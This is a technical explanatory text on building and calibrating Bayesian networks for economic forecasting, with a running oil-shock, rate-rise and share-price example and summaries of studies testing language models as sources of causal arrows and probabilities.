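Rates and share prices affect each other. A rate rise can push shares down, and a fall in shares can persuade the central bank not to raise rates again. A Bayesian network cannot contain both H → M and M → H, because they would form a loop. The forecaster would also have to fill in tables with two probabilities for M given H and two for H given M. Three numbers are enough to fix the joint distribution of two yes-or-no events, so her four would usually contradict each other.

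The remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each period, with arrows that run forward in time. The example below extends the rate and share nodes to a second year, leaving out oil and inflation to keep the graph small. The first-year figures come from the original network, and the second-year figures are invented.

| Node | Event | Parent | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
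| H₁ | A rate rise this year | none | 21.7% |
| M₁ | Shares fall at least 20% this year | H₁ | 26.4% if H₁; 9.5% if not |
| H₂ | A rate rise next year | M₁ | 5% if M₁; 25% if not |
| M₂ | Shares fall at least 20% next year | H₂ | 26.4% if H₂; 9.5% if not |

The loop has become a chain, H₁ → M₁ → H₂ → M₂, and the product rule applies as usual. The effect of this year's rates on next year's is

P(H₂ | H₁) = 0.264 × 0.05 + 0.736 × 0.25 = 0.197

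P(H₂ | not H₁) = 0.095 × 0.05 + 0.905 × 0.25 = 0.231

A rate rise this year makes another next year slightly less likely, because it makes a fall in shares more likely. A fall in shares this year also lowers the chance of a fall next year, from 13.7% to 10.4%, because the bank will probably leave rates alone. A more realistic version would add M₁ → M₂ and H₁ → H₂, the latter because central banks often raise rates several times in a row.

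This kind of network is called a dynamic Bayesian network. Paul Dagum and colleagues developed it for forecasting in the early 1990s. The forecaster usually fills in the tables for one time step and reuses them for every later step, which assumes that the relationships do not change.

The periods have to be short enough to separate action from reaction. In the running example, the bank decides by September 30 but M covers the whole year, so shares might already have slumped by August and deterred the bank from raising rates. The arrow H → M leaves out this influence. To include it, the forecaster could split M into a fall by the end of July, as a parent of H, and a further fall by December, as a child of H.

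### Learning the arrows from data

If there are enough past cases, software can search for the arrows, a task called structure learning. There are two main approaches.

One uses tests of independence. In the PC-stable algorithm, which Scutari and colleagues set out step by step, the software first joins every pair of nodes with a line that has no direction. It then removes the line between any two nodes that prove independent, first on their own, then given one other node, then given two, and so on. With unlimited data from the running example, it would remove the line between S and H because they are independent given I, and the line between I and M because they are independent given S and H together.

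The software then looks for common effects. S and H both have a line to M but none to each other, and the software could make them independent without conditioning on M, so M must be their common effect. It draws S → M and H → M. It leaves the lines from S to I and from I to H without a direction because data cannot determine their directions.

Treating the resulting arrows as causes also requires assuming that the records include every common cause and that no two effects cancel out exactly. For example, if a central bank always adjusted interest rates by just enough to protect shares from oil shocks, the records would show no link between oil and shares, even though oil affected shares both directly and through interest rates.

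The other approach gives each graph a score and searches for the highest. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log-likelihood − (k / 2) × log n

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of probabilities in its tables and n is the number of cases. The second term penalizes complexity. An arrow from inflation to shares would add four probabilities to the running example, so with 100 cases the penalty would rise by 2 × log 100, or 9.2. The data would have to be 10,000 times as probable under the larger graph to offset the increase.

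Checking every graph is possible only for small networks. There are 543 possible graphs for four nodes, 29,281 for five and about 784 billion for eight. Finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of nodes. Kitson and colleagues note that this remains true even if no node may have more than three parents. Most software therefore uses shortcuts such as hill climbing, which starts from a graph without arrows, repeatedly adds, deletes or reverses whichever arrow raises the score most, and stops when no single change helps. The resulting graph may not be the best overall, so programs often restart the search from several different graphs. On simulated and climate data, Scutari and colleagues found that independence tests were often less accurate than scored search and seldom faster.

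The greater obstacle for most forecasters is having too few cases. In *Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data* (2019), BIC scores rose rapidly until the software had about 10,000 to 20,000 cases. The number needed depends on the number of variables and how many states each has. Small networks need fewer cases, but still more than economic history offers. Even if the tables in the running example were exactly right and each year supplied one independent case, the forecaster would need about 420 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that shares depend on rate rises once she knows about oil. Daily prices give many more cases, but they don't help with events that happen once a decade.

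### Language models as proposers of arrows

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes and effects, so they might supply arrows where data are scarce. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, tested this on other researchers' published networks. They gave OpenAI's o3 model every variable's name, description and possible states, and asked for the whole graph at once. The model had to list each node's parents and, separately, all the arrows. If the two lists disagreed or the arrows formed a loop, it had to try again.

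In a second experiment, the researchers added 100 cases of data. Software calculated how each possible change to the proposed graph would affect its BIC score, and another model, GPT-4.1, chose among the ten best changes, up to 20 times. The table shows the average number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals needed to reach the published graph, treating equivalent graphs as the same. A graph with no arrows would have as many errors as the published graph has arrows.

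| Network | Arrows in the published graph | Errors, language model alone | Errors, hill climbing on 100 cases | Errors, language model with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Blockchain | 13 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| Child | 25 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Covid | 34 | 45.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| Disputed3 | 34 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 12.2 |
| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
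| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

With only 100 cases, hill climbing did no better than an empty graph on six of the nine networks. The language model alone beat an empty graph on six, and the two methods combined beat it on eight. All three approaches did worse than an empty graph on Hailfinder, a network for forecasting severe weather. Adding the data made the language model's graph worse on two networks, Asia and Insurance.

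The perfect score on Asia may be partly due to memorization, since textbooks have used this small network of lung diseases for decades. The model made no errors on it even when given only the variables' names. Zhang and colleagues argue against memorization because withholding the descriptions caused many more errors on Hailfinder, but that is weak evidence about Asia. Three of the networks, Blockchain, Covid and Disputed3, come from a recent collection that models are less likely to have seen, and on two of these the language model alone did worse than an empty graph. More advanced models were not reliably better. On Alarm, o3-pro made 44.8 errors and the older GPT-4o made 32.0.

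Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, worked with events in news articles, which are closer to what a forecaster deals with. They had four copies of a language model discuss which events caused which. One concentrated on timing, one on people and things the events had in common, one on whether the second event would have happened without the first, and one on common sense. After up to three rounds, a fifth copy made the final list of causal links. With GPT-4o, this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs) of 79%, compared with 71% for a single direct request.

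The researchers then used such graphs to answer yes-or-no forecasting questions, answering yes if the model could place the event at the end of a causal chain. This method was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% when GPT-4 answered directly, 67.4% for an older kind of model trained on the task and 74.6% for people. The figures suggest that the graph helped a weak forecaster, but they are out of date. Alexander reports that by November 2026 specialized AI forecasters matched or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

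One of the study's errors concerns the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Three of the four copies concluded that depositors' withdrawals caused the collapse, while the benchmark's answer was the reverse. The article reported that the bank failed after depositors rushed to take their money out, so the majority was arguably right. A bank run is a feedback loop in which fear of failure leads to withdrawals, which lead to failure. A forecaster would do better with separate nodes for doubts about the bank, withdrawals by Thursday and failure on Friday.

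These graphs are also not yet Bayesian networks. If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the final copy was instructed to list the first as a cause of the third. In the running example, this would add an unnecessary arrow from the oil shock to the rate rise. The graphs also don't show how strong each link is. A more recent method, *CHAIN* (2026), produces a probability. A language model extracts dated causal links from documents, software calculates an estimate from them, and the final forecast is a weighted average of this estimate and the model's own.

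Even without such instructions, language models tend to draw too many arrows. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked twelve open-weight models, weaker than the leading commercial ones, about every ordered pair of variables in six published networks. When one variable affected another only indirectly, the models called the link direct 40.0% of the time. They accepted reversed arrows 36.0% of the time and other absent arrows 28.2% of the time. In more than 80% of the mistakes about indirect and reversed links, the model stated at least 80% confidence, so a forecaster cannot use stated confidence to find the errors. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be reasonable, because each published graph reflects its makers' choices.

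Agreement between answers to differently worded requests was more informative. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that appeared in the larger models' answers to at least four of five versions of the question, the graphs had 45% fewer arrows, and the share of correct ones rose from 25% to 33%. Since two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong, the forecaster should treat them as suggestions. If a model's answer includes an arrow from the oil shock to the rate rise, she can ask whether news of the shock would still change her forecast of the rate rise once she knew the inflation figure. If it would not, she can leave the arrow out.

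## Setting the probabilities by judgment

The graph in the running example needs nine probabilities. With enough records, the forecaster could estimate them by counting past cases, but there have been few oil shocks, and even fewer have led to a rate rise. For most of them, she has to rely on her own judgment or an expert's.

### From a base rate to a finished table

The best starting point is usually a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Suppose that in three of the past 50 winters, or 6%, oil output fell by the amount in her definition. She might start at 6% and raise it to 10% because of tension near a large oilfield. People who ignore the base rate can make large errors. *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people read about a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.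 The description gave no hint of his profession, so the chance that he was an engineer was 30%, but people's median estimate was 50%.

For conditional probabilities, it often helps to ask about frequencies. The forecaster can ask an expert to imagine 100 years that begin with an oil shock and say in how many of them June inflation would exceed 4%, then ask the same about 100 years without a shock. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argue that this wording reduces several common errors, but it doesn't suit every subject. Two Dutch cancer specialists supplying probabilities for a network on a rare cancer often could not imagine 100 patients with the same characteristics. The same trouble will arise with an event that has never happened, so the forecaster may do better to ask how likely it is in a single case.

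She should also ask in the direction the expert knows. Her table needs the chance of high inflation after an oil shock, but an economic historian may know only that 30.8% of past cases of high inflation followed a shock. Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other:

P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / P(S) = 0.308 × 0.195 / 0.10 = 0.60

If she mistook the historian's figure for the one she needs, she would enter 31% instead of 60%.

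Published sources often cover only one row of a table. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of medical books that report how many tuberculosis patients have a cough but not how many people without tuberculosis have one. Histories of oil shocks probably have the same gap, because they describe the inflation that followed and leave out the years without a shock. The forecaster needs both rows, and in her network 90% of years have no shock.

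Once she has filled in the tables, she can compare what they imply with things she knows but did not enter. Suppose the share index has fallen by at least 20% in eight of the past 60 years, or 13.3%. Her network gives 13.2%, which is reassuringly close. If she had entered 15% instead of 8% for a fall with neither a shock nor a rate rise, the network would have given 18.3%, and she would have had to explain the difference or correct a table. The network also implies that an oil shock precedes 30% of such falls. If she believes the share is closer to half, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

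The rows for the most likely combinations of events need the most care, because errors there move the forecast most. The probability of no shock and no rate rise is 73%, so an error of five points in that row moves the forecast for shares by 3.6 points. The same error in the row with both events moves it by only 0.2 points. Renooij recommends starting with rough numbers, then refining those that affect the result most. The other rows still matter, because if the shock and the rate rise both happen, the 50% in that row becomes the forecast.

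### Biases and how to check for them

Psychologists have found several systematic errors in how people judge probabilities. The table illustrates the main ones with the running example and lists checks that draw on Renooij and the textbook chapter.

| Bias | How it could affect the network | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The forecaster gives 97% to events that happen 90% of the time | Ask separately for the chance that the event does not happen; practise on questions with known answers |
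| Anchoring | After putting inflation at 60% with a shock, she stays too close to 60% for years without one | Ask the questions in random order; begin from a base rate |
| Availability | She overrates oil shocks because the 1973 embargo comes easily to mind | Count all cases in a fixed period |
| Base-rate neglect | A persuasive story about a coming crash takes her straight to 50% | Write down the base rate before reading the story |
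| Centring | On a printed scale, she marks unfamiliar events near the middle | Use odds for rare events, such as 1 in 200 |
| Motivational bias | An expert whose firm sells shares plays down the chance of a fall | Explain that the answer is a judgment and not a promise; ask someone with no stake |

The conjunction fallacy matters less when a forecaster fills in probability tables. In this fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, often because the fuller description makes a better story. The forecaster judges only one event at a time, and the product rule combines her answers into the probability of the whole story.

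The checks may not achieve much. According to *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, attempts to remove bias from human estimates have had very limited success, and it is best to test judgments against whatever statistics exist.

A forecaster can also get a probability from an expert without asking for it directly. In one method, the expert says whether an event, such as a rate rise, is more or less likely than a pointer landing on the red section of a wheel. The forecaster adjusts the red section until the expert finds the two equally likely, and its share of the wheel is the probability. In another method, the expert chooses between a sure sum and a bet that pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if it does not. If she is neutral about risk and indifferent between the bet and $3,000, her probability is 30%. A cautious expert with the same belief might be indifferent at $2,000,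 and the forecaster would wrongly infer 20%.

Both methods are slow. For a large network, a printed scale is faster, and many experts prefer marking one to writing numbers that seem too precise. The Dutch cancer project used a scale with words beside the percentages, such as "improbable" at 15% and "expected" at 75%. The textbook chapter criticizes another of its labels, "uncertain" at 25%, as an ambiguous translation from Dutch. A forecaster who uses words should agree with each expert beforehand on the number each word stands for.

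### When the table is too large

A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no parents has a table of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows. At one minute per row, an expert would need about 17 hours to fill it in. Renooij advises keeping sessions to an hour at most, so the table would take 18 sessions. With three states per parent, the table would have 59,049 rows.

The forecaster can first look for parents to drop, and can also add nodes that summarize groups of parents. Suppose five of the ten causes affect shares only by straining the banks, and the other five only by reducing company profits. Two yes-or-no nodes, "banks under strain" and "profits down", would need 32 numbers each. The share node would then have two parents and four rows, so the total would be 68 numbers instead of 1,024. However, the summary nodes lose information, as the wide inflation band did earlier.

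A third remedy is to fill in the table with a rule. The most common rule, noisy-OR, takes one number per cause and assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and nothing in the background does either. If b is the probability of the effect when none of the causes is present, and pᵢ is its probability when only cause i is present, then

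P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × product over the causes present of (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − b)

In the running example, shares have an 8% chance of a fall with neither cause, 30% with the oil shock alone and 20% with the rate rise alone. Their chances of escaping a fall are therefore 92%, 70% and 80%. The shock multiplies the chance of escape by 0.70 / 0.92, or 0.761, and the rate rise multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.870. With both causes present,

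P(M | S, H) = 1 − 0.92 × 0.761 × 0.870 = 0.391

The division by 0.92 is easy to forget. The 30% and 20% already include the background risk, so using 0.92 × 0.70 × 0.80 as the chance of no fall counts that risk three times and gives a 48.5% chance of a fall.

The correct result is 39%, but the forecaster entered 50%. The gap means she expects the two causes to reinforce each other, which the textbook chapter calls synergy. She may have a good reason. For example, companies that have lost money to high oil prices may need to borrow just as loans become more expensive. If she can't think of a reason, the 50% may be a mistake, and 39% is the better default. Using 39% would barely change her January forecast, lowering it from 13.2% to 12.7%, but it would lower her forecast after an oil shock from 39.2% to 34.2%.

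Noisy-OR saves more work as the number of causes grows. If the forecaster adds the failure of a big bank as a third cause of a fall in shares, noisy-OR needs four numbers, one for the background and one for each cause, instead of the full table's eight. For ten causes, it needs 11 instead of 1,024. If a bank failure alone gives a 45% chance of a fall, the rule gives 64% for all three causes together. The forecaster can also keep her 50% for the shock and the rate rise together and use the rule only for the bank failure. That takes five numbers and raises the figure for all three causes to 70%.

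These calculations leave the background at 8%, which is slightly too high because it allows for bank failures in some of the years with neither a shock nor a rate rise. If such failures have a 5% chance, the background should drop to about 6% once they have their own node.

Noisy-OR does not suit every set of causes. Some causes stop others from having an effect, as a vaccine does with smallpox and a government guarantee for depositors might do with a bank failure. Others cancel each other out. In the textbook chapter's example, swallowing acid or alkali can kill, but someone who swallows both may survive. Before using noisy-OR, the forecaster should ask what happens when two causes occur together, and enter that row of the table by hand if the answer is surprising.

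Noisy-OR applies to events that happen or don't. For quantities with ordered states, such as financial stress from "very low" to "very high", forecasters can use ranked nodes. Each of the five states covers a fifth of a scale from 0 to 1. The forecaster gives every parent a weight, and software centres a bell curve on the weighted average of the parents' positions and reads the child's probabilities from it. Suppose bank losses are high (0.7), household debt is medium (0.5) and foreign debt is low (0.3), and bank losses count three times as much as each of the others. The average is

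(3 × 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.58

With a standard deviation of 0.1, stress has a 54% chance of being medium and a 41% chance of being high. This method needs only three weights and a standard deviation, while the full table would need 500 numbers, four in each of 125 rows. However, an average can understate the risk where one serious problem would be enough to cause a crisis, because two parents in calm states can offset one in an alarming state.

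### Hailfinder

Hailfinder, a network for forecasting severe weather in northeastern Colorado, is an example of a large model built mostly from judgment. Its developers combined weather data with expert knowledge drawn from experience and physics. *Hailfinder* (Abramson, Brown and colleagues, 1996) describes the project, but Edwards, a co-author, later advised against relying on the paper. In a mailing-list message, *Information about Hailfinder* (2000), he wrote that it was "well-supplied with errors" and recommended his own 1998 article in American Psychologist.

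The network has 66 arrows, and many of its nodes have more than two states. The website of the software package bnlearn, which distributes the network, lists six states for the wind field over the plains, including a local pattern called the Denver cyclone. Each row of that node's table needs five numbers, so a single parent with five states would bring the total to 25. Ward Edwards indicated the scale of the task in the title of a 1995 paper about his method, *How to estimate thousands of reliable, valid probabilities*.

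With so many numbers, it was impractical to ask for each one twice to check that the answers matched. Edwards relied instead on what he called an antecedent conditions check, in which the expert compared a node's probabilities under different states of its parents and considered whether the differences made sense. In the running example, the forecaster would compare 60% with 15% and ask herself whether an oil shock really makes high inflation four times as likely. According to Renooij, Edwards found in the 1998 article that when his expert made these comparisons while giving the numbers, the answers had high test-retest reliability, meaning that the expert gave similar ones when asked again.

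This result conflicts with the textbook chapter's advice to ask questions in random order and not to show experts how their answers fit together until they have finished. That advice is meant to prevent anchoring, while Edwards wanted consistent rows. A forecaster could do both by collecting a first set of answers in random order and then going through the rows together. However, high reliability does not prove accuracy, since an expert can repeat the same mistake.

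Edwards also doubted that the research on biases applied to projects like his. In many of the studies that found overconfidence, students answered almanac questions, whereas he was asking trained experts about their own field, with checks along the way. He pointed out that weather forecasters are very well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is good evidence for relying on expert judgment in Hailfinder. It is weaker evidence for doing so in a network about markets, because weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, while someone who forecasts whether the market will crash in a given year gets one result a year.

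### Language models as a source of the numbers

A language model can fill in thousands of rows, a task that would tire a person. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues tested eight models on 80 published networks in fields from medicine to finance. They gave each model the graph's nodes and their descriptions, and asked for the probability of every state in every row. If the probabilities in a row did not sum to 100%, the researchers rescaled them to that total.

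They scored the results by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an estimated distribution Q is from the true one P:

KL = sum over all outcomes of P × log(P / Q)

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the true chance of an oil shock is 10%, an estimate of 15% scores 0.01 and an estimate of 50% scores 0.37. The researchers applied the measure to each network's whole joint distribution and treated the published tables as the truth.

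GPT-4o, the best model overall, was significantly closer to the published tables (p < 0.01) than the strongest baseline, which gave every state in a row the same probability. When the researchers swapped the names of the variables at random, the models did worse than this baseline, so they were using the meaning of the questions. Seven of the eight models did better when asked about each state separately than when asked for a whole row at once. Using the model's internal probability for the word "true" as the answer did worse than picking numbers at random.

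Equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat. In the running example, they would mean a 50% chance of an oil shock, and any sensible forecaster would do better. Nafar and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts, so their results show that the models' estimates contain some information about these subjects, but not that they could replace a specialist's. Of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were near 0 or 100% and worst on those with more uncertain outcomes, which suggests overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern.

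The models' answers were more useful as a starting point for learning from data. Nafar and colleagues treated each answer as a small number of past cases, then added cases sampled from the published network. With only three added cases, the tables were better than those from the model alone or from 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the tables learned from data alone were best. On nine real classification tasks with ten training cases each, adding GPT-4o's probabilities raised the average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.63 to 0.70. However, the researchers had learned the graphs for these tasks from the full training data, which a forecaster with only ten cases would not have.

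All the networks were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*ANCHOR* (May 2026) gives a language model more of the work. For each question with two possible outcomes, the model writes dozens of factors that might matter, then picks the ones that apply to the case. For each factor, it estimates the probability of the first outcome given that factor. Software combines these estimates in two ways, once as if the factors were independent given the outcome and once through a network that groups related factors under common parents. The final probability is a weighted average of the two results.

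The main test asked which of two situations supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they supported it equally, and compared the answers with human judgments. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, *ANCHOR* had an F1 score of 0.606, compared with 0.526 for BIRD, an earlier method of the same kind, 0.470 for asking the model directly and 0.333 for guessing. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the model's probabilities with cruder figures, such as 75% for any factor that supported the first outcome, and the score fell from 0.596 to 0.483. The model's probabilities therefore contained information beyond which outcome each factor favoured.

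These scores measure agreement with human rankings, not with what later happened. A method could rank every pair correctly and still assign a 90% probability to events that happen half the time.

*ANCHOR* also uses the probability of an outcome given a factor as if it were the probability of the factor given the outcome, which would cause errors with rare events. This shortcut is correct only under special conditions, including that the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. In the running example, a rate rise doubles the chance of a fall in shares, from 13.2% to 26.4%. Because 26.4% is below one half, the shortcut would count the rate rise as evidence against a fall. To avoid this, a forecaster who takes numbers from a language model should ask for the entries her tables need, such as the chance of a fall in shares with and without a rate rise, and check them as she would an expert's.

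## Learning the probabilities from historical records

The forecaster can use historical records to correct the probabilities she set by judgment, a task called parameter learning. It is easy to confuse with updating on news, which leaves her tables unchanged. When the June inflation figure comes out at 5%, she enters it as evidence, and her probability of a fall in shares rises from 13.2% to 24.9%. By October she also knows whether the bank raised rates, and she can use that case to revise the table in which she put the probability of a rate rise after high inflation at 70%. Dagum, Galper and Horvitz (1992), in *Dynamic Network Models for Forecasting*, call entering evidence a belief update and revising the tables a model update.

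A forecaster who confuses the prior probability with the updated one can count the same evidence twice. For example, observing high inflation raises the probability of an oil shock from 10% to 30.8%. If she wrote 30.8% into the table for oil shocks and then also entered the inflation figure as evidence, the network would give 64%.

### Counts and a prior weight

To combine a judgment with records, the forecaster decides how many past cases her judgment is worth. This number is its prior weight, or equivalent sample size. The revised probability is

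(prior weight × judged probability + times the event happened) / (prior weight + number of cases)

Suppose she gives her 70% the weight of 10 episodes, then finds 12 past episodes of high inflation, six of which led to a rate rise:

P(H | I) = (10 × 0.70 + 6) / (10 + 12) = 13/22 = 0.59

The records alone would give 50%. Her forecast for shares moves only from 13.2% to 12.9%.

The formula comes from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability p. Its density is proportional to

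p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Here a and b act as counts of cases with and without the event. The forecaster starts with a = 7 and b = 3, adds the six rises to a and the six other episodes to b, and ends with 13 and 9. The mean m is a / (a + b), which is now 59%. The standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1). The standard deviation falls from 13.8 to 10.3 percentage points, so she is still quite unsure of the 59%.

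For a node with more than two states, the Dirichlet distribution works the same way, with one count per state. If she had split the bank's options into a rise, a hold and a cut, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, her starting counts would be 7, 2.5 and 0.5. Adding records of six rises, four holds and two cuts would change the probabilities to 59%, 30% and 11%.

Heckerman shows that she can revise each row of each table separately in this way if the records are complete and learning about one row does not change her view of any other. The second assumption is doubtful here. If the bank reacts to high inflation less often than she thought, she may also want to lower her 10% probability of a rise when inflation is low.

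She can find her prior weight by asking how far one more case would move her. With a weight of 10, one more rate rise would take her from 70% to 8/11, or 73%. If she thinks it would take her to 80%, her weight is only 2. She can also calculate the weight from a range. *aHUGIN* (Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen, 1992), which describes software that revises its tables after every case, gives the example of an expert who says a probability is about 35% and lies between 30% and 40%. The paper treats the five points on either side as one standard deviation, which implies a weight of 90 cases. Since people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, this method will often overstate the weight. The software's default weight for a yes-or-no event is 10.

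Different rows usually deserve different weights. *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks* (1995) warns that a single Dirichlet prior over the whole joint distribution allows only one overall weight. In the running example, high inflation occurs in 19.5% of years, so giving that row a weight of 10 would imply experience equivalent to 51 complete years. Those 51 years would include 37 with neither a shock nor a rate rise, so her 8% chance of a fall in shares in such years would get a weight of 37, though she may know much less about it. The paper suggests imagining that she started in ignorance and then saw a set of past cases, some with missing values, that would have led to her present views.

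### Which numbers deserve the effort

The twelve episodes took some work to collect and moved the forecast by 0.3 points. With a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster would have known to expect a small change. In the simplest version, she varies one table entry at a time and recalculates the forecast. How much an entry matters also depends on how wrong it is likely to be, so the table below includes an estimate of each entry's typical error. The estimate divides 60 years of records among the rows according to her own probabilities, then uses the standard deviation of a beta distribution with each row's number of cases.

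| Table entry | Value | Effect on forecast of a 10-point error | Cases in 60 years | Typical error in the entry | Resulting error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 10% | 2.9 | 60 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| High inflation, if shock | 60% | 0.1 | 6 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| High inflation, if no shock | 15% | 0.6 | 54 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Rate rise, if high inflation | 70% | 0.3 | 12 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| Rate rise, if not | 10% | 1.0 | 48 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
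| Fall in shares, if shock and rate rise | 50% | 0.5 | 3 | 25.0 | 1.2 |
| Fall in shares, if shock only | 30% | 0.5 | 3 | 22.9 | 1.2 |
| Fall in shares, if rate rise only | 20% | 1.7 | 10 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| Fall in shares, if neither | 8% | 7.3 | 44 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

(Effects and errors are in percentage points.)

Half of the variance in the forecast comes from the last row and another quarter from the row above it, so she should spend her time on estimating what shares do in ordinary years and after rate rises. If the nine errors are independent, together they give the forecast a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Simply counting the crashes in 60 years would give 4.3 points, so the network hardly improves the precision of the January forecast, but it does give her the conditional forecasts.

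The ranking changes once news arrives. After an oil shock, the last row has no effect on the forecast, while a 10-point error in either row with a shock moves the forecast by about five points.

Varying one entry at a time also misses how entries interact. Doubling the chance of a shock to 20% would raise the forecast by 2.9 points, and adding 20 points to both rows with a shock would raise it by 2.0. Doing both would raise it by 6.9, because the larger effect of a shock then applies twice as often. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) vary many entries at once and calculate how much of the forecast's variance each one accounts for, alone and in combination with others. On eight networks, including Hailfinder, their software's average running times ranged from 0.35 to 13.4 seconds.

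A small error in a Bayesian network's probability tables can noticeably change its results, although early experiments suggested that networks are generally insensitive to such errors. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, describe a network in which a fire or tampering can set off an alarm, and people may then leave the building. If there is a report of people leaving but no smoke, the probability of tampering is 50%. Increasing the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises the result to 65%.

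They also prove a limit on such effects that holds in any network. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If a forecaster changes one entry for a yes-or-no node, the odds of any forecast, given any evidence, change by at most the same factor as the odds of that entry. Lowering P(H | I) from 70% to 59% divides its odds by 1.62, so the forecaster could have known before recalculating her forecast that her 13.2% would stay between 8.6% and 19.7%.

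Small probabilities in a network need particular care because a change from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds. The theorem also helps explain why the experiments were reassuring. They tested medical diagnoses to which the networks already assigned a probability of at least 90%, and probabilities that high have little room to change. Forecasts of market events are usually less certain.

### Thin data for rare events

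Suppose the forecaster goes back 80 years and finds five oil shocks, two of which led to a fall in shares of at least 20%. If she starts with a flat prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a and b both begin at 1. The estimate is then (1 + 2) / (2 + 5), or 43%, with a 95% range from about 12% to 78%. Narrowing the range to ten points either side of the estimate would require more than 90 shocks, which would take nearly 1,500 years at the same rate.

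Her table needs even more detail, because it separates shocks with a rate rise from shocks without one. If one of the two shocks with a rate rise led to a fall, the estimate for that row is 50%, with a range from 9% to 91%. If neither did, the raw count would put the probability of a fall in those circumstances at 0%, and no other evidence could raise it. The flat prior gives 25% instead. Nafar and colleagues found that a language model's estimates still improved the typical network learned from 1,000 simulated cases, because unlikely combinations of parent values rarely appeared in those cases.

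This uncertainty is tolerable for the January forecast, which would be about 10% if the chance of a fall after a shock were 12%, and about 17% if it were 78%. Once a shock has happened, though, the records alone are of little use, and she has to rely mostly on judgment. If she gives the network's 39.2% a weight of 10, updating on the five shocks raises it to 39.5%. The standard deviation is then 12 points, compared with 17 under the flat prior, but the extra precision comes entirely from her own opinion.

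An expert who cannot estimate a probability may still know whether a factor raises or lowers it. *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (2005) uses this knowledge to improve estimates from small samples. Suppose shares fell in two of the ten years with only a rate rise, but in neither of the two years that also had an oil shock. Taken literally, these records imply that oil shocks protect shares. If the forecaster is sure that they don't, she can require the probability of a fall to be at least as high with both events as with a rate rise alone. The best fit then pools the two groups and gives each a probability of 2/12, or 17%.

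### Missing records

Some past cases will be incomplete. Suppose the inflation figures for four other years are lost, and the bank raised rates in all four. Leaving those years out wastes information, because a rate rise is a sign of high inflation.

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm fills such gaps with probabilities. Starting from her revised table, the forecaster calculates that a year with a rate rise had high inflation with probability 59%. She therefore counts each of the four years as 0.59 of a high-inflation case and recalculates the table:

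P(H | I) = (13 + 4 × 0.59) / (22 + 4 × 0.59) = 0.63

With the new table, each of those years was 60% likely to have had high inflation, so she repeats the calculation. The answer settles at 63.1% after two more rounds. In practice, software revises all the tables together. *New Advances and Theoretical Insights into EDML* (2012) explains that no round makes the data less probable, but the process can stop at a solution that is best only among similar solutions. Users therefore run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

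The filled-in counts can create false confidence. If the forecaster knows that inflation was high in some year but not what the bank did, adding 0.59 of a rise and 0.41 of a non-rise leaves her estimate unchanged. It still increases her total by one case, even though that case adds no information about the probability she is estimating.

Missing data cause a worse problem when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Heckerman's example is a drug trial in which patients drop out because they have become too sick. Financial records have the same weakness if a database drops companies that go bankrupt, because crashes then look milder than they were. The basic EM algorithm does not correct for this bias.

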